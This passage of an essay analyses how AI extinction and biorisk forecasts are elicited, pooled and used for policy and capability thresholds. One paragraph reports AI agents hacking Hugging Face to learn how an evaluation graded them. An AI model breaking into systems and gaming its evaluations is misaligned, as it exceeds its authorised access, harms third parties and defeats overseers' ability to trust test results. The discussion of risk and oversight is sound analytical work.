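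The institute has been testing such methods in a project led by Pavel Atanasov. Participants estimate rare risks whose true frequencies are known, so the researchers can see which way of asking gives the most accurate answers. By September 2024 they had forecasts from a few hundred people. Karger said some methods were producing more accurate answers than others, but he didn't know whether this would hold in a larger sample.

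Morris describes further plans to test whether top forecasters' judgments about tiny probabilities are consistent with each other, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the truth. The results would bear on an argument from some supporters of the precautionary principle that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, policymakers should treat the smaller forecast as if it were the larger. Pinsent objected that people mostly err by giving estimates that are too high. In Pinsent's view, people who say 0.001% often mean something far less likely, because 0.001% already sounds like the most improbable thing they can imagine. The public survey is consistent with this objection, though it can't show that the lower answers were the accurate ones.

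### Splitting an event into steps

Forecasters can also estimate a small probability by multiplying several larger ones, which are easier to judge. The chance of extinction equals the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that the catastrophe, if it happens, leads to extinction. Vasco Grilo, also replying to Morris, suspected that many participants pictured a loss of 99% to 99.99% of humanity when they forecast extinction. A 99% loss would leave 80 million people alive, while reaching the tournament's limit of 5,000 survivors would take a loss of 99.99994%. Grilo suggested asking about intermediate losses and expected the resulting estimates of extinction to be much lower.

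The tournament's medians allow a rough version of this check. Dividing the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI by their 2.13% for an AI catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity killed) implies that about 18% of such catastrophes would end in extinction. To go from 90% of humanity to 5,000 people, the number of survivors must fall tenfold about six times, so each fall would need a probability of about 75%, given the previous one. For nuclear war, the superforecasters' medians were 4% for catastrophe and 0.074% for extinction, which implies about 51% for each fall. A ratio of two medians is not any one person's belief, but people can still debate whether these figures are plausible. The higher figure for AI makes sense if the AI is trying to kill the survivors, but much less if the deaths are an accident.

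Splitting an event into a chain of steps and multiplying their probabilities can also create errors. A forecaster who knows nothing about any step and answers 50% each time gets 1.6% from six steps and 0.1% from ten, so the result depends on how finely the argument is divided. The chain also leaves out any route to the event that skips one of its steps. Listing many routes to extinction tends to raise the total estimate, while dividing one route into many steps tends to lower it, so a careful forecaster would try both methods and look for the reason if the results differ.

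### Paying people to predict each other

The tournament rewarded participants for predicting other participants' forecasts. This method, called reciprocal scoring, is meant to give them a reason to think hard about 2100, which better wording doesn't do. Karger and colleagues tested it on short-term questions with 1,500 members of the public. They paid one group nothing for accuracy, a second group according to what happened, and a third for predicting superforecasters' answers. The second and third groups did about equally well, and both did better than the first.

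This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but the target group was known to be accurate on such questions. Karger notes that someone paid to predict a random New Yorker's answer to a hard question might just say 50%. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* shows that even specialists can predict another group's views poorly.

The tournament participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower estimates of risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports their estimates for extinction from all causes by 2100. The best fifth of superforecasters at this task gave 0.4%, and the worst fifth gave 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the best predictors plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best. Another possible explanation for part of the gap is that people tend to assume others think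 as they do. Someone who believes the risk is 32% will therefore guess too high for both groups, whose medians were 1% and 6%, however well they understand the arguments.

### Five estimates and three averages

Even with perfect wording, a group's estimates have to become one number before anyone can compare them with a limit. Suppose five people put the chance of some catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 3% and 20%. The mean is 4.7% and the median is 0.4%. A third summary, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability to odds o = p/(1 − p), multiplies them together and takes the fifth root:

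pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × o₃ × o₄ × o₅)^(1/5)

The result is about 0.005, which is a probability of about 0.5%. With a limit of 1%, the risk of catastrophe is too high according to the mean but acceptable according to the other two. The next table shows what happens if one person changes their answer.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five | 4.7% | 0.4% | 0.50% |
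| 20% becomes 50% | 10.7% | 0.4% | 0.65% |
| 0.01% becomes 1 in 15 million | 4.7% | 0.4% | 0.12% |

The mean suits someone who thinks one of the five people is right but doesn't know which. A one-in-five chance that the true risk is 20% already implies a risk of at least 4%, whatever the other four believe. The mean is also the only one of the three that ensures the pooled chances of extinction from AI and from everything else add up to the pooled chance of extinction. Its weakness is that the highest estimate supplies 85% of the total here, which is appropriate if the person who said 20% has a serious argument but absurd if they meant "I don't know".

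The median limits the effect of careless answers at either extreme, as long as they come from fewer than half the group. It didn't help in the public survey, because the new wording changed most people's answers. The median also doesn't reflect how high the highest estimates are, since it would still be 0.4% if the top two were 80% and 90%. This makes it a poor basis for calculating expected harm, though it is a fair summary of a group's opinion.

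The geometric mean of odds treats each estimate as a noisy reading of the same underlying number, equally likely, roughly, to be ten times too high or ten times too low. This assumption is reasonable for people with similar information and skill. A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk* calls the method a good default for such peers, but allows several exceptions and notes objections from the philosopher Toby Ord. Another advantage is that if new evidence triples everyone's odds, the pooled odds triple too, whereas the odds implied by the arithmetic mean of the probabilities rise by a factor of only 2.4.

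But this method gives very small forecasts enormous influence, and a single answer of zero makes the result zero. In the tournament's data, *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* found that 13 of 161 forecasts were no higher than about one in 8 trillion, and some participants, mostly superforecasters, had answered exactly zero. The analysis leaves out the zeros because nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive. However, this raises the average and excludes people who probably meant that the risk was extremely low.

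How large a disagreement looks also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Before any discussion, the tournament's superforecasters gave extinction from AI by 2100 a median chance of 0.5%, and the AI experts gave 6%. By the end, the gap had halved, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger notes that the ratio matters more for calculating expected damage, and the level matters more for judging whether a risk is below 1% or 5%.

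For a decision about a 1% limit, the mean seems the best starting point, because it gives weight to the possibility that the most worried person is right. Before relying on it, a regulator should find out why that person said 20%. If it was a guess, the regulator could drop it, and the mean of the other four would be 0.9%, just under the limit.

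## The argument that AI extinction forecasts are too unreliable for policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that forecasts of human extinction from AI are little more than guesses, and that governments shouldn't base costly rules on them. They object to the lack of evidence behind these forecasts, though they accept in principle that unique events can be given probabilities and don't mind academics and companies making such forecasts. In their view, a forecaster can persuade a skeptic by pointing to similar past cases, deducing the number from a reliable theory, or showing a good record on other questions. They think all three methods fail for extinction from AI.

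### Past cases, theories and track records

Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of a reference class, meaning a group of similar drivers. Their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they include, but that is accurate enough for insurance. Choosing a reference class is harder in world politics. Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Extinction from AI is even less like any recorded event. People have compared it to the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

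Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use asteroids to show what a theory would have to supply to support a risk estimate. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Researchers can use data from nuclear tests and some physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The nearest equivalents for AI rest on the assumption that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much shakier than the basis for the asteroid estimates, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the AI.

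Even a large dataset may not make an extinction forecast reliable. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, discusses a list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks whose death tolls follow a regular curve. Extending the curve to the whole human race gives a chance of 3 in a billion that terrorism will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the curve has held over only about three powers of ten in the number of deaths, and the extrapolation adds seven more. A slight downward bend in the curve would make the estimated probability at least a thousand times smaller.

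The remaining basis for trusting a forecast is the forecaster's record, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a good record in geopolitics is irrelevant to extinction from AI. Similarly, few people would believe an excellent election forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year, because the two subjects have so little in common. Narayanan and Kapoor add that scores are bad at revealing errors about rare events, and that nobody can wait until 2100 for a result. Reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters to predict each other's forecasts, avoids the wait but doesn't supply the missing evidence. They also suspect that it will work less well in future, because forecasters can now start from the tournament's published medians.

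### What governments owe the people they restrict

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify. The restriction would harm companies and people who benefit from these models, so the government would owe them a better explanation than the median answer of a group of forecasters.

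This is a strong objection to basing policy on numbers alone. A superforecaster's good record does not explain to a business owner why a new rule should close their business. But a government that permits AI development also relies on a disputed belief, that the danger is small enough, and an AI catastrophe would harm people who never accepted that belief. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a related argument about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on. Because doing nothing is also a choice, people who manage risks often have to use imprecise and disputed expert estimates.

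### How many questions separate F from G

Narayanan and Kapoor support their doubts about track records with a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, answer questions whose true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so an event with a 0.2% chance gets 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that F would need to answer about a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of getting a better average log score than G, and about a trillion for the Brier score. They conclude that a systematic tendency to overestimate very small risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

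These numbers are so large because F and G answer different sets of questions, and most of the variation in their scores is luck. One may get more toss-ups, or be luckier on them. F has an advantage only on the 1% of questions with true probabilities below 1%, and luck on the other 99% hides it. If F and G answer the same questions, they give identical forecasts on that 99%, so the luck cancels out.

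The effect on the number of questions is easy to calculate. Let d be F's average advantage per question, and let v be the variance of the difference between the two forecasters' scores on a question. The number of questions needed is roughly

N ≈ 2.7 × v / d²

where 2.7 is the square of 1.645, the number of standard deviations that gives a 95% chance on a bell curve. G's lowest forecast is ε, which is 0.01 here.

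| | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average advantage, d | ε²/4 = 0.000025 | ε³/3 = 0.00000033 |
| v, different questions | 0.5 | 0.078 |
| N, different questions | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| v, same questions | ε²/4 = 0.000025 | ε⁴/3 = 0.0000000033 |
| N, same questions | 108,000 | 81,000 |

With different questions, these totals are somewhat higher than Narayanan and Kapoor's, because theirs are orders of magnitude that leave out the constants. With the same questions, about 100,000 are enough under either score, and only about 1,000 of those have true probabilities below 1%. The formula is slightly optimistic because it assumes a bell curve, which is a rough approximation when only about five of those 1,000 events will happen. A more exact calculation gives about 140,000 questions for the log score and 100,000 for the Brier score.

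If G assigns a 1% probability to each of 1,000 events, about ten should happen. Their true probabilities average 0.5%, so the expected number is only about five. A shortfall that large would be fairly unlikely if G were right, which confirms that about 1,000 relevant questions is the right scale.

G's bias is therefore detectable in principle. A tournament could leave out the other 99,000 questions and ask only about unlikely events. Kalshi's markets have already covered more than 12,000 events of all kinds. The events would have to be independent, and real forecasters would be harder to tell apart than F and G, who know every probability above 1% exactly.

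Larger errors can be detected with far fewer questions. Narayanan and Kapoor also imagine a forecaster who says 1% for events whose true chance is one in a million, and they argue that no scoring rule penalizes this adequately. Average scores do hide overestimates of this kind, but a regulator can detect them by counting how many of the events happen. By the rule of three, about 300 independent events would be enough. About 300 would also be enough to detect the opposite error, a forecast of one in a million for events with a 1% chance.

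Track records still cannot test very low probabilities. A test needs about 10/ε questions with true probabilities below G's lowest forecast, ε. That is 1,000 questions if the lowest forecast is 1%, 10,000 if it is 0.1% and 10 million if it is one in a million, so no track record will ever show whether a forecaster who says "one in a million" should have said "one in two million".

It is harder to find enough comparable events. Nobody has 1,000 independent cases, or even 300, in which a new technology might have killed everyone. Adding coups, Oscar upsets and product launches could make the sample large enough, but it raises the reference class problem again. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against track records depends on that problem, and the very large numbers from their thought experiment add little to it.

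### When the argument for safety is wrong

Forecasters without a relevant record can still offer an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for allowing for this. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe occurs is then one in a million. Adding the chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe still occurs brings the total probability of catastrophe to just over one in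 a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

Experts probably make serious mistakes more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of their papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. Many flawed papers would still escape retraction. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though a dosing error can kill. Ord and colleagues recommend judging the theory, the model and the calculation separately, because an argument can fail in any of the three.

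The correction matters much more for very low forecasts than for moderate ones. An increase of 0.001 percentage points doubles a forecast of 0.001% but raises a forecast of 10% only to 10.001%. For AI, the correction mainly challenges people who put the risk of extinction at one in a million or less. They need to be almost certain their reasoning is sound, or have separate grounds for thinking extinction would be extremely unlikely even if that reasoning is flawed. A second, independent argument for safety would help, since both arguments would then have to fail.

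Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom making a similar point about errors in risk assessments, but they conclude that any forecast that allows for such errors is partly a guess, because no model can estimate the chance that it is itself wrong. That is true, but making no allowance for error amounts to guessing that the chance of error is zero.

Forecasters can also overcorrect for possible flaws in an argument. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked how likely a giant eruption at Yellowstone is in the next 50 years. He says 5%, because 99% certainty that it won't happen feels overconfident to him. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. A flaw in an argument for safety doesn't by itself make a catastrophe likely, so forecasters need a separate reason for the value they give P(X | not A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument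 is flawed.

### Hickman's case for using the forecasts

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that probabilities are useful to policymakers even for events without a clear reference class. Hickman works in forecasting, at Metaculus and previously at the Forecasting Research Institute. Everyone makes claims about the future. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, write about policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", and a probability would show readers how small a risk they mean.

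Putting numbers on forecasts also shows how much new evidence would change people's views. Hickman imagines an optimist who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and a pessimist who puts it at 10%. Both would raise their estimates if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The optimist, who gives such an attack a 1% chance, would go up to one in a thousand. The pessimist, who gives it an 80% chance, would go up only to 10.2%.

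The optimist's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, alone contributes 1 in 100,000 to the total risk, which is ten times the optimist's original figure. This mistake in the example supports Hickman's case for using numbers, because nobody could have found it if the optimist had only called extinction "very unlikely".

Hickman's main evidence is Metaculus's question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The community prediction was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, less than two weeks before the invasion, while newspapers were publishing contradictory headlines. This is a good example of forecasters responding to news, but it gives little support to any particular forecast of extinction by 2100, because it is one question, the forecasts were never low, and the answer came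 within months.

Hickman also argues that people who are repeatedly right about AI progress probably understand it better than people who are repeatedly surprised. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, and support forecasts of AI milestones because forecasters can build a relevant track record on them. But a regulator who trusted only the most accurate forecasters would still not know which extinction forecast to use, because short-term accuracy in the 2022 tournament was unrelated to views of long-term risk.

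One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a different problem, which more accurate forecasts wouldn't solve. Forecasts of extinction usually include a guess about what governments will do. If forecasters say 1% partly because they expect strict rules, a government can't cite that 1% as a reason to have no rules. To judge a rule, a regulator needs one forecast of the risk with the rule and another without it.

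### Doubt about high estimates and low ones

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the forecasts are unreliable, the true risk could be much lower than forecast, but it could also be higher. Another reader asked how, with so much uncertainty, Narayanan and Kapoor could say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asked how large the increase would be.

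Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this in a footnote, where they argue that people who want to restrict others' freedom rely on high estimates and so have the burden of justifying them. If anyone called for restrictions because the risk was low, low estimates would need the same scrutiny. This is a reasonable way to assign the burden of proof, but it isn't evidence about the size of the risk, and a failure to justify high estimates doesn't show that the risk is low.

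Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to think the forecasts are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Both effects are plausible, though nobody knows how large they are. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would trust the forecasting experts if they had to choose one group. The tournament's first results, published the next year, showed that the AI experts had predicted AI progress more accurately, though this is little evidence of who is more accurate about extinction.

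They also argue, less convincingly, that because the log score penalizes a mistaken 0% so heavily, a forecaster with only a rough range in mind should choose a number near the top of it. But as they acknowledge in another footnote, a proper scoring rule rewards reporting the mean of the range. If someone thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 3%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is about 1%. Reporting 1% is not an exaggeration, because that is the probability this person should use when betting.

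Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". This test rules out every measure whose only benefit is preventing extinction, however high the true risk is, so it isn't neutral between high and low estimates. The reader who asked about restrictions suggested also checking that policies would be helpful if the risk were high. Some policies would pass both tests, but when the tests conflict, a government still has to judge how likely the danger is.

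### Probability and confidence

Separating the size of a probability from the quality of the evidence for it makes Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint easier to assess. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, use "confidence" for the latter, meaning how sound analysts think the basis for their estimate is. Someone who gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning may have a rigorous study that shows an even race, or may know nothing about the election. The probability is the same in both cases, but confidence is much higher in the first.

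Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into three parts:

- the reliability of the available evidence, meaning how little the estimate depends on what the analyst believed beforehand
- the range of estimates that reasonable people could hold
- how much the estimate might change with new information

In standard decision theory, the reliability of the evidence behind a probability doesn't affect a one-time choice, so a 5% probability justifies the same bet whether the evidence for it is strong or weak. But many people think that governments shouldn't cause harm without concrete evidence. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President George W. Bush with low confidence that a building in Syria was part of a nuclear weapons program. His confidence was low because analysts, though virtually certain that the site was military, had found no other parts of the program. Bush decided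 not to attack, because his policy required evidence of an imminent threat.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite this framework and say that AI extinction forecasts do badly on reliability and on the range of reasonable opinion, which seems right. It is less clear how quickly new information will help. Even one of the best questions from the project with 22 participants would barely narrow the gap between the opposing sides by 2030.

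Low confidence is a reason to look for better evidence and to avoid harming people based on a guess, but it doesn't justify replacing 1% with 0.01% or leaving the number out. An adviser can report a 1% risk, say that confidence is low and give the range of serious estimates. The evidence that officials can use such a report is encouraging but limited. In a survey experiment, national security professionals took all three parts of confidence into account when they judged high-stakes decisions. In another, people with no training could distinguish the three parts when making political forecasts. Neither result shows that officials would understand the difference between 0.1% and 0.01%.

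Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that analysts can always condense a wide range of probabilities into a single, clearer estimate. In 2011, President Obama's advisers put the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at anywhere from 30% to 95%, and Obama found the discussion confusing. Any sensible average would have fallen between those limits, which differ by a factor of about three. Estimates of the probability of extinction from AI can differ by a factor of a thousand or more, so the choice of average matters far more.

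### The policies Narayanan and Kapoor prefer

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor repeated their case against risk probabilities in *AI as Normal Technology*, a longer essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They added that the effects of policies are also uncertain, and that it is unclear even whether a restriction would reduce or increase the danger. They prefer policies that do no harm if the underlying assumptions are wrong and that people with different values can accept. Examples of this approach, which they call resilience, include research on risks, monitoring of how people use AI, protection for whistleblowers, early warning systems and better defenses against attacks. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, such as requiring licenses to build powerful AI or banning open models, because they think it would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few companies.

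The same essay calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions and causes enormous harm, a "speculative" risk. In the essay, "speculative" means that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle whether it is. Its example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to setting such risks aside. The asteroid example supports this objection, because a 2% chance of impact was a reason to keep measuring and would have been a reason to prepare a response if the measurements had taken years.

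*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from May 2026, treats government action as a matter of degree. It argues that an intervention needs a stronger justification if it is precautionary, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. It describes voluntary testing of models before release as fairly mild and says it could give defenders time to prepare. It still prefers measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their systems.

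Kapoor and Narayanan changed some of their views after AI agents broke into real computer systems in 2026. In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at tasks such as hacking. They now call for AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, for more investment in methods for controlling agents, and for standards for how companies govern themselves.

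Kapoor and Narayanan also write that AI agents "might soon" make widespread cyberattacks possible, and that the evidence already warrants urgent action even though nobody can be certain. This is a decision based on a coarse probability. The evidence is much better than it is for extinction, because it includes actual break-ins, but they still had to judge how likely a much larger harm was before it had happened.

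## Capability thresholds and the forecasts behind them

Most safety rules at AI companies concern what a model can do, although companies could instead limit the probability that their models cause a disaster. A company names a dangerous ability in advance, such as helping someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon, and plans safeguards for models that have it. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, describes such abilities as ones that would pose "intolerable levels of risk" without sufficient safeguards.

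A model's abilities are easier to check than the probability of catastrophe. People who put that probability at 0.1% and at 10% can still agree on whether a model passed a virology test. The probability also depends on who uses the model, what protections surround it and what other companies release. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that developers and governments can change the odds of catastrophe, so it is a mistake to think of AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds.

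But choosing a capability threshold still requires two forecasts. One is how much the ability would raise the risk:

added risk = P(harm | models have the ability) − P(harm | they don't)

A capability threshold depends on two forecasts. The first is how much risk models add at each level of ability. A company that sets a threshold has judged that the added risk below it is acceptable. The second is when models will reach the threshold, because the safeguards have to be ready by then. A company can leave both numbers out of its policy, but its threshold and schedule imply rough values for them.

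### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gave numbers for both forecasts. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The experts included heads of molecular biology labs, researchers at think tanks and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. Twenty-seven of them had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work, and 78% of the 46 had a doctorate. As in the 2022 tournament, people already interested in the danger may have been more likely to take part.

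Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, whether by accident or on purpose. They then estimated it again for each of 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a particular ability in the first quarter of 2026. In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong.

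| Situation | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The generalists' forecasts were similar. The safeguards in the last row include protections against jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions) and a ban on releasing the most powerful models for anyone to download. Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Together these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk. No developer could achieve that alone, since it can protect its own models but can't make DNA companies screen orders or stop a competitor from publishing a model.

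In the table, the median expert gave a higher risk for a high test score than for the influenza scenario. This is surprising, because a high score is only indirect evidence that AI could help someone make a virus, while in the influenza scenario AI already helps half of non-experts make one. The gap is small enough to be noise in a group of 46, so it is safer to read both figures as "between 1% and 2%" than to rely on the difference.

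Most participants didn't expect AI to match the best virologists until after 2030. Working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI could probably also perform strongly on long-form questions about biological threats, another of the listed abilities.

The early arrival also undermined the 0.3% baseline, which depended on the expected date. If q is the chance that AI reaches the virology result by early 2026, and r is the risk in 2028 if it doesn't, then

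0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r

Even if r were zero, q could not exceed 20%. The medians of a group don't have to satisfy this equation exactly, but experts who thought the result likely would have needed a higher baseline to be consistent. By the experts' own figures, the best estimate for 2028 was closer to 1.5% once o3 had matched the virologists. A regulator who continued to use 0.3% would have been relying on an outdated forecast.

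### A late date and an untested risk

The experts' forecast of the date proved clearly wrong within months. Their forecast of the risk can't be judged yet, because one year without an epidemic would barely favor an annual risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5%. By the rule of three, ruling out a 1.5% risk would take about 200 years without such an epidemic, and AI would change during that time.

The experts' mistake about the date could mean that 1.5% is too low or too high. They may underestimate AI in general, including how much it could help an attacker, and correcting for that would raise the 1.5%. Or the test may have been easier for a language model than they realized, in which case passing it is weaker evidence of practical laboratory skill and the figure would be lower.

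The 1.5% also doesn't measure the effect of one ability alone. If AI matches top virologists by early 2026, it is advancing quickly and will probably have other dangerous abilities by 2028, which the experts may have included in their forecasts. A company that kept one virology model off the market therefore couldn't claim to have cut the risk from 1.5% to 0.3%.

Laboratory trials can test part of the path from a test score to an epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts with the results of a randomized trial by the research group Active Site, which measured how access to language models affected people's performance in the lab. Superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than biosecurity or virology specialists did. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their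 estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their estimates also moved closer together, though this agreement is not evidence that they are right.

Participants also said that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from using AI, they would expect the chance of an outbreak to double. In the earlier study, a good score on a written test multiplied the median expert's estimate of the risk by five. The comparison is loose, because the later forecasters may have started from a higher baseline that already allowed for better AI. Still, a company that treats a fivefold rise in test results or laboratory skill as a fivefold rise in danger is making an assumption that these forecasters did not make. Even a perfect trial would not show how many people with the necessary skill would attempt an attack, or whether the disease would spread.

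### Percentiles, lead times and margins

A company can protect itself against a forecast date that turns out to be too late, even if it can't improve its estimate of the risk. Suppose that on January 1, 2027, a company forecasts when its models will be able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. It gives a 10% chance by July 1, 2028, and a 50% chance by January 1, 2030. The safeguards take a year to build. The table shows what happens if the ability arrives on October 1, 2028.

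| Date used for planning | Work starts | Safeguards ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | January 1, 2029 | January 1, 2030 | 15 months late |
| 10th percentile | July 1, 2027 | July 1, 2028 | 3 months early |

If the company planned around the median but began work as soon as a test revealed the ability, it would still be a year late. It would have to hold the model back for that year or release it without adequate protection. Planning around the median leaves a 50% chance of being late even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated.

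The right percentile depends on the costs of being early and late. Let c be the cost of having safeguards ready a month too soon, including wasted work and needless restrictions on users, and let L be the cost of a month without them. If both costs grow steadily with time, the total expected cost is lowest at the percentile

q = c / (c + L)

Planning around the median therefore makes sense only if a month's delay in protection is as bad as a month of unnecessary protection. If the delay is nine times as bad, the company should plan around the 10th percentile, and if it is 99 times as bad, the 1st.

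The epidemic study gives a rough idea of L. In the influenza scenario, the safeguards reduce the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points, or about 0.07 points a month. Since the epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, each month's delay would cause at least 70 deaths on average. This estimate covers all the safeguards worldwide and depends on a conditional risk that nobody has been able to test.

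An early percentile can also be too late. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts both put the chance of an AI gold medal at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 below 10%, so a plan based on either group's 10th percentile would have assumed a date later than the actual one. Forecasters who are surprised by AI's progress probably need to move their early percentiles as well as their medians.

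A company can add protection by setting the threshold below the level it considers dangerous. The margin has to cover how far models could improve before the next test and while engineers build the safeguards:

margin = monthly improvement × (months between tests + months to build safeguards) + allowance for test error

Suppose that models become dangerous at 80 points on some test, scores rise by 2 points a month, the company tests every three months, and safeguards take a year to build. Scores could rise 30 points in those 15 months, so the margin is 30 points, plus perhaps 5 for test error, since users may find ways to get more out of a model than the testers did. Work on safeguards should therefore start at 45. If progress is speeding up, the margin needs to be larger.

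A low threshold can require safeguards for harmless models. One remedy is to start building the safeguards at that threshold but apply them to users only at a higher one. For its threshold on AI research, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mentions the related option of adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger less demanding protections.

Companies also have to forecast how long safeguards will take. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company decided in February 2026 to build a system that could find jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would meet its target of January 1, 2027, but it finished on October 6, about seven and a half months after setting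 the goal. One successful project can't show that such estimates are usually reliable, and testing a safeguard is only part of building one. Seven months is also a long time when an ability can appear almost five years earlier than forecast.

### Thresholds at three companies

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on July 8, 2026, covers four kinds of danger. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, with one threshold for help with known weapons and another for help with new ones. The third is AI systems with enough access and independence to sabotage important work, especially inside AI companies. The fourth is AI that automates research, for now mainly AI research.

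OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for similar dangers. The table compares Anthropic's 2026 wording with that in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025). Either company may have since changed its wording.

| Company | Biological weapons | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons with potential for catastrophic damage | AI can replace all the company's research staff at competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles because of automation |
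| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices to create known threats | AI outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help for attackers with low to medium resources to add expected harm on a severe scale | AI can automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at comparable cost |

The three biological thresholds are similar, since all concern help for people who couldn't otherwise make biological weapons. Google DeepMind's comes closest to stating the forecast behind it, because it refers to expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. The thresholds for AI research differ more. OpenAI's entry in the table is the higher of its two levels, and the lower is AI that helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. Someone who thinks the danger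 begins when the pace of progress doubles would consider a threshold of fivefold acceleration much too late.

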